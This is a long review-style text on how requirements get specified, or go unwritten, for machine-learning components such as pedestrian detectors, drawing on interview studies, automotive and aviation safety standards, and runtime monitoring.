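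The data scientist who called predictive power a functional requirement described a client whose staff had entered data in ways that the company's incentive system rewarded. A model trained on these data did well in development but was useless in operation. Someone who knew the business might have warned him about the data.

Still, Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees did not ask for what the two propose, and none of them were requirements engineers. The same data scientist doubted that writing requirements on data would be useful: "You could try, but it won't help." He saw the data as fixed. This is reasonable for a bank that has only its own records, but a carmaker can send out test cars to collect more data in snow.

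### Whether the model or the product comes first

Nahar, Lewis and colleagues grouped the 28 organisations they studied by the order in which they set requirements for the model and the product. Fourteen build the model first. In these, the model team usually starts the project, and the model's capabilities largely determine the product. If a separate product team joins later, it has little power to ask for something different.

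The product comes first at 12 organisations, often because it already exists and the company wants to add a feature. The product team then sets limits on the model, such as how quickly it must respond. Product teams also supply the data at seven organisations, including five of these 12. "I had no say on that," one member of a model team said about the choice of data. The remaining two organisations develop the model and the product in parallel.

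For an emergency brake, it matters whether the detector or the product requirement comes first. If a car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², a detector that finds people up to 50 metres away lets it stop in time from about 93 km/h. If the model team has already built that detector, the product team must limit the brake to that speed or ask for a better detector. If the product team has already promised customers a brake that works at 100 km/h, the detector must find people about 57 metres away, whether or not the model team can build one that does. Either way, the calculation requires facts about the brakes as well as the detector.

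Model teams often lack the product knowledge needed to write a specification. Five participants in the study by Nahar, Lewis and colleagues said they had to guess the intentions behind sparse requirements without knowing much about the eventual product. All five worked at organisations that build the model first, where there may not yet be a product team to ask. Eight participants said they had to understand the whole product to work out what the model should do, which sometimes meant bypassing the product team and going directly to the client. Seven of the eight also worked at model-first organisations.

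At organisations that built the product first, the problem was more often that the product team knew too little about machine learning. Four of the six participants who said this worked at product-first organisations. These numbers are small, and Nahar, Lewis and colleagues report that product-first organisations also often fail to turn product requirements into clear requirements for the model. Their example is the model team that was unsure of its intended domain, although they list that organisation as building the model first.

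A model team that has to guess what is required may also leave its data collectors unsure what to collect. One of the five participants said that data collectors don't always understand what data the team needs, because the project isn't always explained to them.

### Carmakers and their suppliers

In the car industry, the model team and the product team often work for different companies, so they need a contract to settle what colleagues could settle in conversation. An engineer told Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues that customers send very abstract requirements, such as "never miss a single pedestrian, ever". The engineer then breaks these down until each component has a requirement it can meet.

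Another participant in the same session said that carmakers press suppliers for better-defined quality metrics, but that it is "very hard for us to come up with them". One reason may be that a supplier can't tell which errors matter without knowing how the car will use the detector. The carmaker knows this but doesn't know what a detector can achieve. Both remarks come from one session, and only one of the five companies in the study was a supplier, so they may describe a single team's experience.

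Carmakers also see little of how suppliers build what they sell. The system safety engineer in the study said that a carmaker can normally see the details only at joint reviews on the supplier's premises, because the details are intellectual property. F, a developer and test engineer in the ten interviews about safety-critical systems, similarly said that the team could see the model's inputs and outputs, but the supplier didn't want to reveal all the details. When the car behaved wrongly, the team couldn't tell whether it had misclassified something, planned badly or carried out a good plan badly. F added that the neural network is itself a black box, so full disclosure by the supplier would remove only part of the difficulty.

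This secrecy matters more for some requirements than for others. A carmaker can check a detector's recall at 20 metres by running the detector on the carmaker's own images. It is much harder to check that two detectors rarely fail together, as the earlier failure budget requires. If one supplier builds a camera channel and another a laser channel, and neither reveals its training data or labelling rules, the carmaker can't tell whether both networks were trained on the same bad labels. The suppliers can't write this requirement either, because neither sees the other's component.

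Secrecy would also affect formal verification, because proving a property of a network requires its weights. A carmaker without the weights would depend on the supplier to run the proof, but the supplier would still need the carmaker to specify the property.

A carmaker and its supplier both need evidence for the same safety case. One interviewee in a study by Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues expected requests for full documentation, traceability and an account of the process behind the machine learning, and described the work as a joint venture. Another said that a carmaker can't simply believe a supplier's claim that the software will work, but has to find out what data the supplier used and collect evidence in case someone sues.

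Participants in the study's workshop also voted on which issues between companies mattered most. Of 46 votes, shared tools received ten, transparency nine and contracts three. The participants seem to have cared more about seeing each other's work than about the wording of agreements, but so few votes are weak evidence.

The researchers who conducted the ten interviews suggested that requirements engineers could help balance a supplier's secrecy against the information needed for a safety argument. Of the six experts who rated this idea, two strongly agreed, two agreed, one was neutral and one disagreed. Four of the six also agreed or strongly agreed with a recommendation to avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property, while one was neutral and one disagreed.

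Six people can't represent an industry, but there is good reason for doubt. A requirements engineer can list what a safety argument needs to include but has no authority to make another company disclose it. That probably takes a contract clause, which the carmaker has to negotiate before choosing the supplier.

### What ML practitioners and safety engineers lack

Safety engineers use established methods to work out what a part must not do. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 people who assess the risks of ML systems at six companies what they thought of two of these methods.

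Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system part by part. Engineers list what each part does and how it can fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for how serious it is, how likely it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores and deal with the highest results first. If a detector's failure to find a child scored 10, 3 and 8, for example, the result would be 240. (Rismani and colleagues describe the detection scale the other way round, but then failures that are easy to detect would rank as the riskiest.)

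System theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses that people want to prevent and examines how the parts of a system control one another. In an emergency braking system, where a computer controls the brakes, engineers would ask what happens if the computer doesn't brake, brakes for no reason or brakes too late, and then look for possible causes of each. One possible cause is that the check for unfamiliar images rejects a real pedestrian, as happened with SMIRK's construction worker. The engineers could then require that the check never reject a person within the car's stopping distance, a requirement they couldn't write by looking at the detector alone.

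The participants had no expertise in safety engineering. They heard a five-minute introduction to each method and discussed it for about ten minutes. They strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a useful structure, but they saw problems in applying them to a model. They could name ways for a model to fail but doubted they could name them all. One research scientist said that the functions inside a large network have no clear boundaries, which makes them hard to list the way one lists a machine's parts. Another said that people often can't tell whether a future harm is 10% or 90% likely, so they can't give it a meaningful score.

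Some gaps were in the companies rather than the methods. STPA's second step requires a model of the entire ML system, and one participant found it very difficult to get people to write one down. A product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". These were first impressions from people who deal with social and ethical risks, such as discrimination, so engineers who work on physical safety might find the methods easier to apply.

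The studies provide less evidence about what safety engineers lack, because so few took part. In the ten interviews about safety-critical systems, four people said they could see the model only as a black box, which left them without insight into how it might fail. Safety engineers need that insight to list failures for an FMEA and to identify their causes for a fault tree.

An ML practitioner and a safety engineer working together would therefore help less than hoped. The safety engineer often can't inspect the network, and even the ML practitioner, who can, is unable to list the ways it fails. Together they could at least test the model under conditions the safety engineer considers dangerous and record where it fails.

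Many developers adapt models released by other organisations instead of training their own. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 such developers, a survey of 86 more and 874 recorded incidents. Half of the interviewees relied on outside companies to follow practices that prevent failures. Fourteen tested models for failures, but only five described studying information about a model beforehand, and only three described working out what would be sensitive for the software's users. Most apparently looked for failures in what they had built without first stating which failures would be unacceptable.

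Gao and colleagues deliberately focused on general-purpose software, and only two of their 16 participants worked on safety-critical systems, so carmakers may well do better. But the results fit a worry among Rismani and colleagues' participants that nobody knows how to apply FMEA or STPA to a model with no defined use. The company that trains a general model doesn't know which errors will be dangerous in a product it has never seen. The product's developer knows, or could find out, but may assume that the company has already dealt with them.

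The risk of unintended use could easily be left out in this way. Developers surveyed by Gao and colleagues rated it the least important of eight concerns, though still at 4.21 out of 5. It played a part in 31% of the incidents.

### Disagreement, or nobody in charge?

People in these studies disagree openly. One project manager wanted to claim no false positives, but the model team knew that was impossible. In the survey, 39% of respondents chose resolving conflicts as one of the hardest parts of defining requirements. Participants in Rismani and colleagues' study said companies reward research teams for publishing and product teams for launching, so neither group welcomes someone who slows them down by assessing risks.

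But these disputes are mostly about what to demand, which data to use or when to launch. The interviewees more often describe writing the specification as a task that belongs to nobody in particular, and rarely as one that two teams both want. A product manager asked Rismani and colleagues whether the research team or the product managers should check that a test dataset is representative. A program manager described teams that were struggling to decide for themselves what was fair enough, and worried about being liable for a wrong answer.

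One survey seems to contradict this, because only one of the 249 problems respondents described with understanding the problem and its requirements concerned the definition of roles and responsibilities. However, 29 were about poor understanding of the business, 25 about clients or experts who were unavailable or not engaged, and 30 about unclear goals or requirements. A project in which nobody owns the specification would probably have all of these problems, although a busy client could cause them too. On balance, the evidence points more to missing owners than to rival ones, but none of the studies was designed to distinguish the two.

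Researchers could ask every team on a project who is responsible for a particular requirement, such as how far away the detector must be able to find a child. The answers would show whether two teams are in dispute because both claim the requirement, or whether it has no owner because each team names the other.

### Possible owners

The knowledge needed to specify a pedestrian detector is probably spread out roughly like this:

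| Decision | Who knows enough to make it |
|---|---|
| At what distance a miss becomes dangerous | The carmaker, which knows the brakes and the top speed |
| What recall is achievable at that distance | The model team, once it has trained a model |
| How many images should show children or darkness | The carmaker for the roads, the model team for the detector's weaknesses |
| How to label unclear cases | Annotators, who see them, and the developers who use the labels |
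| How many failures two sensors may share | The carmaker, if its suppliers disclose enough |

Requirements engineers could collect these answers and notice when one is missing, as they are trained to do. They couldn't supply most of the answers, and Vogelsang and Borg say requirements engineers would first have to learn how measures such as precision and recall work. Few ML projects seem to involve requirements engineers, and none of the studies compares projects with and without them. Someone could make a rough comparison from the raw survey answers, which are public, but only about 19 respondents said requirements engineers handled their requirements.

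Joint teams would bring more of the knowledge together. Nahar, Lewis and colleagues recommend involving data scientists when a product team negotiates its requirements. Only two of the organisations they studied develop the model and the product in parallel. These reported fewer problems, and a participant at one of them said that working this way helped to discard unrealistic requirements early.

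Another organisation in the same study shows that a joint team isn't enough. It had a single team of eight people with fairly equal power, building a health product for a government client. Two of the five participants who had to guess at requirements worked there. The client was distant and gave feedback only when something went wrong, so the missing information was outside the team.

Some carmakers are trying partnerships with suppliers. An interviewee told Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues that a purchasing manager usually sends a blueprint to five vendors and picks the cheapest. The interviewee said this was already hard for ordinary software and is practically impossible for machine learning. The interviewee's company chose a supplier it could talk to over others that were cheaper or might have been more accurate. The company and its supplier can then change the requirements as they learn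 what the model can do, without renegotiating the contract each time.

A loose agreement suits a component whose performance nobody can predict when the companies sign. In the study by Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 19 participants said that the uncertainty of machine learning made it hard to estimate development time. But a loose agreement also makes it harder to compare suppliers or to establish who pays when a detector isn't good enough. Partners who share responsibility for safety may also each assume that the other has checked something.

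For a car, the carmaker seems best placed to own the specification, even if suppliers draft much of it. Only the carmaker knows how the detector, the brakes and the other sensors will work together, and it has to show that it took proper care. It also needs to name someone who can decide what to do when the model doesn't match the requirement. If the brake needs a detector that works at 57 metres and the supplier's works at 50, that person must choose between lowering the top speed at which the brake operates and delaying the car.

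## Why do requirements go unwritten or out of date?

Testers can only check that a detector finds people from far enough away if someone has recorded the required distance. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* reports a survey in which 171 people answered a question about how their teams document requirements. The most common answer was notebooks (37%), followed by user stories (36%), lists of requirements (30%) and prototypes (24%). About 17%, or 29 people, said their teams don't document requirements.

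A notebook is a file where a data scientist keeps short pieces of code, the results of running them, and written notes. It is a good record of what someone tried, but a tester who wants to know what the detector must do has to find the right note among the experiments and guess whether it still applies. Respondents could choose several answers, so some teams that use notebooks probably also keep a separate list of requirements.

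Respondents also said that only about 45% of their projects went into production. A careful specification can look like wasted effort when the team will probably drop the prototype.

### A text classifier in Brazil

Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, traced the requirements of one project from January 2025 to March 2026. The team was building a program to sort citizens' proposals by theme for Brazil's national participation platform, which had received more than 60,000, too many for officials to read. The team never had to argue that its program was safe, because a wrongly sorted proposal injures nobody. Carmakers do have to make that argument, so they probably write down more of their requirements.

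The project had no specification, so the researchers reconstructed one from 43 items: code changes, task descriptions, meeting notes, notebooks and presentations. They merged different wordings of the same need, which left 95 requirements and criteria. They counted each as formalised if a task description or meeting note stated it explicitly.

| Kind | Found | Formalised |
|---|---|---|
| What the program must do | 21 | 13 |
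| Qualities it must have | 12 | 6 |
| Conditions for accepting a result | 23 | 13 |
| Ways of evaluating the program | 22 | 6 |
| What would make the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 38 |

Only 40% of the requirements were formalised, even by this lenient test. Interviews with six participants brought up another 21 requirements, and including them would lower the share to 33%. However, the researchers counted any condition the program had to satisfy to be accepted, integrated or used. A narrower definition would have produced fewer unwritten requirements.

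The most important requirement was the list of themes. At first the team used a method that groups similar texts without any list. People from the government, the team and the platform's moderators then worked on a dictionary of categories. It seemed nearly finished when someone responded, "that's not at all what I want". The team eventually adapted a vocabulary that the federal administration already used, though the official in charge thought it was only "the best parameterized one available at that moment". Having fixed categories also helped change the method, because the team could now label examples, train a classifier on them and count its errors. No requirements document recorded the list, the earlier attempts or the change of method.

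The team discovered other requirements when it connected its program to the rest of the platform. The product needed three categories with a score for each, but the program returned one category with three scores. The team had developed the program on computers with graphics processors, but the production computers had none.

The researchers could assign 93 items to a phase of the project, and 57 of these first appeared after the initial phase, by the end of which the team had already built its first models. The timing is approximate, because the phases with the most new requirements were also the ones when people wrote the most task descriptions.

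Participants often recognised a bad result without being able to define a good one. One expected "a high hit rate" but admitted that nobody had defined what that would be. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that experiments are part of discovering requirements, and suggest that each experiment report include a field for any requirement it revealed. For example, an engineer who saw a pedestrian detector miss a man carrying a ladder could use that field to record that the detector must find people with large objects.

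This case covers a single project, and the lead researcher was an engineer on the team who interviewed his own colleagues. The researchers found no evidence that the classifier went into production, so it can't show what harm the unwritten requirements would have done there.

### What people check by eye

*It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe about turning ML prototypes into products. The questions were about engineering work rather than requirements, but the answers help explain why so many requirements go unwritten.

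Someone working in a notebook runs the code one step at a time and looks at each result. If a table has too many missing entries, they stop and fix it, applying a data requirement without needing to write it down. Once the code runs automatically, nobody looks at each result, so practitioners have to turn their judgement into explicit checks, such as a permitted range of values or a maximum share of missing entries. One participant wrote the program to stop when the data failed such a check. Shome and colleagues call this postponed work "oversight debt", which is their term, not the practitioners'.

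When a team moves to production, it has to write down some requirements, but it writes down only those it remembers applying. An engineer who looks through street images every day may notice a smear on the lens without thinking of a clean lens as a requirement.

Data scientists often explain their choices in notebooks, and these explanations can get lost when the code moves elsewhere. Three participants stressed the importance of keeping them. Two complained of maintaining "two versions of the same file", one for experiments and one for production, which can become inconsistent. Another recalled that developers had chosen not to tell the operations team about their decisions, to save time. A changed database query could then have caused "close to millions of euros in damages".

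### Requirements debt

Even a written requirement can stop matching the product. Saeeda and Abraham count this as part of requirements debt. The term compares skipping an update to borrowing, because the team saves time now but has extra work later. The researchers argue that careful teams build up this debt too, because models change faster than documents.

An invented example shows how it could happen to a pedestrian detector:

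1. **The sensor changes.** A carmaker switches to a wider-angle camera, which halves the focal length from 1,000 pixels to 500. Everything in the image becomes half as tall.
2. **The model changes.** Engineers retrain the detector on images from the new camera.
3. **The requirement stays the same.** It is still to find every pedestrian at least 23 pixels tall. With the old camera, a person 1.7 metres tall was that size at about 74 metres, but with the new one they are that size at 37 metres. The detector can meet the requirement while missing everyone beyond 37 metres.
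4. **Validation falls behind.** The old test results came from the old camera, so the team has to repeat the tests. If a full test takes six weeks and the team retrains every two weeks, it produces 26 models a year and can fully test only eight.

Saeeda and Abraham call the mismatch in the third step "semantic drift" and the result of the fourth step a "validation backlog". The interviewees they quote mostly describe the first two steps. One mentioned new cameras, laser scanners and thermal imaging, and another said "even the same hardware can behave differently because of new software". A third said risk analysis gives different scores as tools and methods change, so testing has to adapt.

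None of the published quotations describes an outdated written requirement or a test that a team had put off. The researchers infer a build-up of "verification debt" from one remark, "You move from binaries into quantum in the future." The chain is plausible, and the example shows that one missed update can be enough to cause it, but these quotations don't show how often it happens.

Retraining can make part of a safety case out of date even when the model still meets its overall target. One ML engineer said the main requirement on a new model is that any regression "is justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". The detector in the earlier example misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. If retraining changes these figures to 1.5% and 5%, overall recall on a test set with 5% of its pedestrians at night rises from 98.05% to about 98.3%, so both models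 meet a 98% target. But the new model misses 50% more pedestrians by day, and any part of the safety case that relied on the 1% figure is now wrong.

### Learning requirements or fixing them in advance

Some engineers, like the one who planned to learn from road tests, think constant change is normal for ML component requirements. Another of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees said that requirements "should reflect your current best interpretation". The Brazilian project supports this view, since the people who rejected the category dictionary probably couldn't have written a better one at the start.

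In traditional safety practice, by contrast, engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power validate a system against fixed requirements, and the safety argument then stays largely the same until the next design change or certification, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

Teams have good reason to set the requirement before measuring the detector's performance. If a team measures 94% recall and then sets the requirement at 93%, the detector is bound to pass, and passing doesn't show whether 93% is safe.

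Repeated attempts also weaken a test. Suppose that an inadequate detector has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a team tests 20 inadequate versions, each on new images, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A team that learns by testing therefore needs a final test it hasn't learned from, with a pass mark it set beforehand.

Lee and colleagues argue that AI undermines the traditional method, partly because when a company builds on another firm's model, that model may change without notice. This is a serious problem for products built on large language models. It matters less for a detector whose weights the carmaker controls, since the carmaker can keep them fixed until it has tested a replacement.

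The disagreement also shrinks when people say which requirements they mean. Another of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees expected the requirements on a car's functions to be the same in 100 years, while the technical requirements below them change. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) similarly has a team start from safety requirements for the whole system. If the model then fails some of its own requirements, the team may have to collect other data, retrain the model or reconsider those requirements. The team can therefore add a requirement to detect people carrying ladders without changing the goal of not hitting anyone.

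Relaxing a requirement or narrowing the operational design domain after a failure is harder to justify. Without a figure derived from the safety goal, nobody can tell whether the original figure was stricter than the car needs or the team is excusing a dangerous detector.

### Versioned requirements

A team can get some of the benefits of both approaches by numbering the versions of its requirements. It keeps each version fixed while testing against it, then uses what it learns to write the next one.

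*T-Reqs* (Knauss, Liebel and colleagues, 2018) describes a tool, developed with the telecommunications company Ericsson, that stores requirements as text in git, the system many programmers use to track changes to code. Any team can propose a change to a requirement, and git keeps the earlier wording. *Automated Configuration Synthesis for Machine Learning Models* (2024) extends the tool to machine learning.

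A team could link version 4 of the requirement for the detector with the new camera to the camera, the training images, the trained model and the test results. Changing the camera would then flag every linked item for review. These links depend on good records. One of Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees stressed the need to track exactly which data trained a model, but a data engineer on the Brazilian project said its training data could not be traced.

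Romao, Araújo and colleagues tried a form of versioning at a Brazilian cybersecurity company from June to November 2025 (*Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2026). The team there was building models to detect scam messages and unsafe websites. It divided the work into "Layers of Done", each a version of a model with its own measures and conditions for acceptance. The first layer was a stand-in that imitated the model's output, so programmers could start on the rest of the product. A later layer was good enough to release, and further layers improved on it.

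The ten team members and two managers who gave their views were mostly positive. Several said an early working version kept the team from endlessly chasing 99% accuracy. But managing the versions took substantial effort, and people didn't return to the initial specification as often as intended, so it risked becoming a "dead document". The lead researcher also helped the team use the method, and the trial didn't compare the team with one that worked without it. The product wasn't safety-critical, so the trial doesn't show whether versioned requirements can support a safety case.

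Lee and colleagues propose versioning the safety case too, with software that updates it after each round of design or testing. A literature review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), calls the general idea "continuous recertification" and cites SMIRK as an example of the monitoring and review involved. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, so it can't show how well recertification works for cars on the road. Saeeda and Abraham suggest a simpler aid, a register of the tests a team still has to repeat. This would at least let whoever decides whether to release the next model see the backlog.

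### Recovering requirements from model cards

Versioning can't help with requirements that nobody wrote down, but other documents may contain some of the missing information. A model card describes a trained model's intended use, performance and limitations, and a datasheet describes how a dataset was collected and what it contains. In *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025) tried to derive requirements from ten of each, which contained more than 1,200 sentences in total.

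They judged that on average 83% of the sentences in the model cards and 88% of those in the datasheets were potentially relevant. They then tried to rewrite these sentences in three established formats:

| Format | How it works | Share of relevant sentences captured, by document |
|---|---|---|
| EARS | Fixed sentence patterns with "shall" | 37% to 79% |
| Rupp's template | Similar patterns, but also allows "should" and "may" | 41% to 80% |
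| Volere | A form with fields for reasons, risks and dependencies | 23% to 74% as requirements, 100% with background facts |

The documents often repeated the same point in different words and mixed broad aims with small technical details. Limitations were especially hard to rewrite as requirements. One datasheet mentions that a method for detecting changes in satellite images is not 100% accurate. Rewriting this as "The method shall be 100% accurate" would produce a requirement, but it would misrepresent the datasheet.

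These results are probably better than a typical company would get, because the researchers deliberately looked for good examples. They also counted a sentence as relevant if it described almost anything the model does, and such sentences are much easier to find than statements of what the model must do. For example, one recovered requirement, that a model "shall be a 1.3B parameter Transformer model trained with human feedback", describes a model that had already been built and so meets the requirement automatically.

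A safety engineer would probably find the background facts more useful. The model card for Llama 2, a language model, discloses that its developers tested it only in English, so a company that wants to use it in Portuguese knows it must run its own tests. A datasheet might similarly disclose that a collection of street images contains no snow. A carmaker could not derive a figure for a detector's recall from that, but it would know not to assume that a detector trained on those images works in winter.

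## Do safety standards and runtime monitors supply what is missing?

A team without a usable specification may look for one in a safety standard. For carmakers this is mainly ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety in road vehicles. Five of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed found the standards at their companies unsuitable for ML, and the published quotations contain two reasons.

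C, a principal engineer, said that ISO 26262 specifies how many faults per hour are acceptable in hardware and how to achieve that, but "for the software side, it doesn't give any failure rates". The standard instead regulates how teams develop software. H, a requirements engineer, wanted to know how to tell whether data are representative, and said that "ISO 26262 is not covering that right now".

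ISO 26262 and aviation guidelines both separate hardware from software, and a learned component fits neither category well. Reviewers can apply ISO 26262's software rules to the code that runs the network, but not to the learned weights, which determine whether a detector finds a child.

### Newer standards for cars

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. A pedestrian detector can run exactly as its developers built it and still miss a man carrying a ladder, because nobody in its training images looked like him. The standard's term for such a weakness is "functional insufficiency". Teams have to look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is much the same routine described by the engineer who kept adding limitations to the ODD until the team could accept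 the remaining triggering events. The team also sets its own criterion for "acceptable", which might be fewer collisions than human drivers have.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. It appeared in December 2024, after Heyn and colleagues had published their interviews. Its clauses would lead the developers of a pedestrian detector to write down:

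- the inputs that the detector must handle
- which wrong outputs matter, and limits on how often they occur
- the metrics and thresholds that will show whether the detector stays within those limits
- requirements on the datasets, and how the team will check and maintain them
- what the team will do once cars are on the road, such as collecting data and approving retrained models
- an argument that all this makes the component safe enough for the vehicle.

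The documentation therefore now has a place to address H's complaint about representative data, so a reviewer can notice if a team has left it out. But the test engineer can't find out from the specification how many images should show darkness. ISO explains in the introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has too many uses and changes too quickly. The specification offers principles for an argument that each project has to make for itself, and leaves hazard analysis to the older standards.

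This seems right for numerical requirements. A detector in a parking aid and one in a motorway driving system need different ranges and different recall, so a single figure would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But a team that can't derive a figure from its safety goal still won't be able to with the specification.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers AI in safety functions in any industry. Teams use it to classify an ML component by what it does in the system and by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. Existing standards such as ISO 26262 are enough for Class I. A pedestrian detector presumably belongs in a higher class, given what the interviewees said about ISO 26262. The classification helps a team see how much extra argument it needs, but not how well the detector has to perform.

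### Aviation

The interview studies did not include aircraft makers, but aviation regulators and standards committees have described the same problem. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing aviation standards to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs in the EU, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 to show companies what it was likely to expect of them. EASA describes the 283-page document as a first set of "usable objectives" but not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Each objective states what a company must show, for example that its data are complete and representative, but the company has to work out what evidence would be enough. Pai found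 that the available aviation guidance does not explain how to derive a performance requirement from a safety objective, which metrics to choose or what values to accept.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that it may be hard to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by deriving requirements from the level above. The regulator shares the car engineers' complaint about requirements breakdown. The paper suggests questions for authorities to ask companies, and a company that can't answer them at least learns what its specification is missing. The questions include what the system should not be used for, how the company selected and labelled its data, and whether its evidence covers abnormal and edge cases.

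EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have had a joint committee on AI in aviation since 2019. Its main document, ARP6983/ED-324, was in its seventh draft when committee members described it to the US aviation regulator in August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The first published version is meant to cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service.

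It also stops at development assurance level C, on a scale from A to E that ranks how serious a failure would be. Levels A and B are for failures that could kill people. The limit would allow Pai's warning system for "No Entry" signs, because the pilots are looking for the signs too, but probably not a component as critical as a car's only pedestrian detector.

The committee's slides describe safety in ML as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The draft therefore treats a performance target as the safety requirement, and this has the same drawbacks as any average score. Under the slides' approach, engineers also set requirements for the whole system first and use them to guide performance and data quality, which is better than taking the 93% figure from a worked example.

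The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and was then aiming to publish in June 2026. The page for its European half, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027, so engineers who want to see how someone else chose a threshold may have to wait until then.

| Document | Covers | Status in early December 2026 |
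|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Cars | Edition of 2022 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Any industry | Edition of 2024, a technical report |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Cars | In print since December 2024; ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 |
| EASA concept paper | Aviation | Issue 02 in print; EASA took comments on a proposed Issue 03 until 12 August 2026 |
| EASA's specifications on trustworthy AI | Aviation | Proposed in November 2025 |
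| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Aviation | Draft |

American authorities appear to be no further ahead. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report to the US transport department on work from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Systems that change after approval

ED-324 avoids one problem by excluding models that keep learning in service. Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman (2023), in *Safety assurance for automated driving systems that can adapt using machine learning*, interviewed experts from regulators and industry about cars that would keep learning in service. Regulators' views are useful here because the studies of how engineers specify ML components include no regulators.

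The experts strongly supported requiring developers to produce a safety case and operators to keep a safety management plan for as long as the system is in use. They also strongly supported letting a system change itself within boundaries a regulator has approved in advance, but they disagreed about whether a person should have to oversee each change.

They thought the boundaries would be difficult to state. A regulator can easily approve the condition that a car never exceeds 60 km/h, whatever it learns, but it is much harder to write a condition that the car must not become worse at finding pedestrians. Retraining can improve recall at night and reduce it by day, so somebody has to decide in advance which groups of pedestrians to measure separately and how much recall any of them may lose. The developer needs the same list of groups and limits for its original specification.

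### From a data requirement to a runtime check

A runtime monitor could make up for a weak specification by catching errors as they happen, but the team has to specify the monitor too. Of the 194 statements that Heyn and colleagues collected, 77 were about specifying runtime monitors.

The simplest monitors come straight from data requirements. Suppose tests show that a detector becomes unreliable in dark images, and the team decides to require a minimum brightness. On the usual scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, a monitor can calculate the average of an image's n pixel values and raise an alarm if

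(1/n) × [p₁ + … + pₙ] < 40

The people who collect data can use this number to identify images that are outside the requirement, and the car can use the same number to detect when its camera is producing such images. This check is easy to program and test.

Average brightness may be the wrong thing for the monitor to check. Suppose the headlights of an oncoming car fill a tenth of the image at full brightness (255), while everything else, including a pedestrian, has a value of 20. The average is 43.5, so the monitor raises no alarm although the pedestrian is in the dark. Now suppose a street lamp lights a tenth of the image, including the pedestrian, to a value of 200, and the rest is at 10. The average is 29, so the monitor raises an alarm although she is easy to see. Measuring the brightness around the pedestrian would be better, but the monitor would first have to find her, which is the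 detector's job.

The team also has to specify what happens after an alarm. If a car has a driver, its automatic emergency brake can switch itself off and show a warning light, but a driverless car has to slow down or stop somewhere safe. The team must decide how many dark images in a row justify that.

Many data requirements can't be turned into runtime checks. "Varying weather conditions" doesn't specify anything a programmer could calculate. A requirement that a fifth of the images show a street at night is precise, but it applies to the whole collection, so no single image can violate it. A monitor could compare the proportions over several weeks and reveal that customers drive at night more than the team expected. That would help the team improve the next version of the model, but it wouldn't protect a pedestrian in front of a car running the current one.

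### Confidence scores

Five interviewees had trouble defining the metrics, goals or limits for a monitor. An obvious metric is the confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that a detector assigns to each box it draws. F, the developer and test engineer, asked which score would ensure that the model had classified something correctly. J, a functional safety manager, agreed that confidence is important but asked, "what can actually go wrong here?"

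A detector that gives a score of 0.9 may be right more or less often than nine times out of ten. Engineers can calibrate the scores, adjusting them until they match the results on test images, but the match holds only on average. For example, a detector might give a score of 0.9 to 1,000 detections, 800 by day and 200 at night. If 760 of the daytime detections and 140 of the night-time ones are correct, then 900 of the 1,000 are correct and the score is perfectly calibrated, even though the detector is right only 70% of the time at night.

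Confidence scores are even less useful for missed objects. If a detector overlooks a pedestrian completely, it draws no box, so the monitor has no score to check. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists confidence calibration in an annex of possible measures, but ISO labels the annex "informative", so it doesn't require calibration or set a target score for it.

### Unknown failures and limited computers

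For conventional parts, engineers can usually describe how a fault develops and what it looks like. If a broken cable makes a radar repeat its last reading, a monitor can check for a reading that never changes. Heyn and colleagues explain that engineers have no such failure model for a network they can see only as a black box.

Without a list of failures, a team doesn't know which symptoms its monitor should look for. The monitor may instead check whether an image is unlike the training data, as SMIRK's does, but this doesn't establish whether the detector is wrong. SMIRK's detector was right about the construction worker whom the check rejected, and it could also miss a person in an image that resembles the training data.

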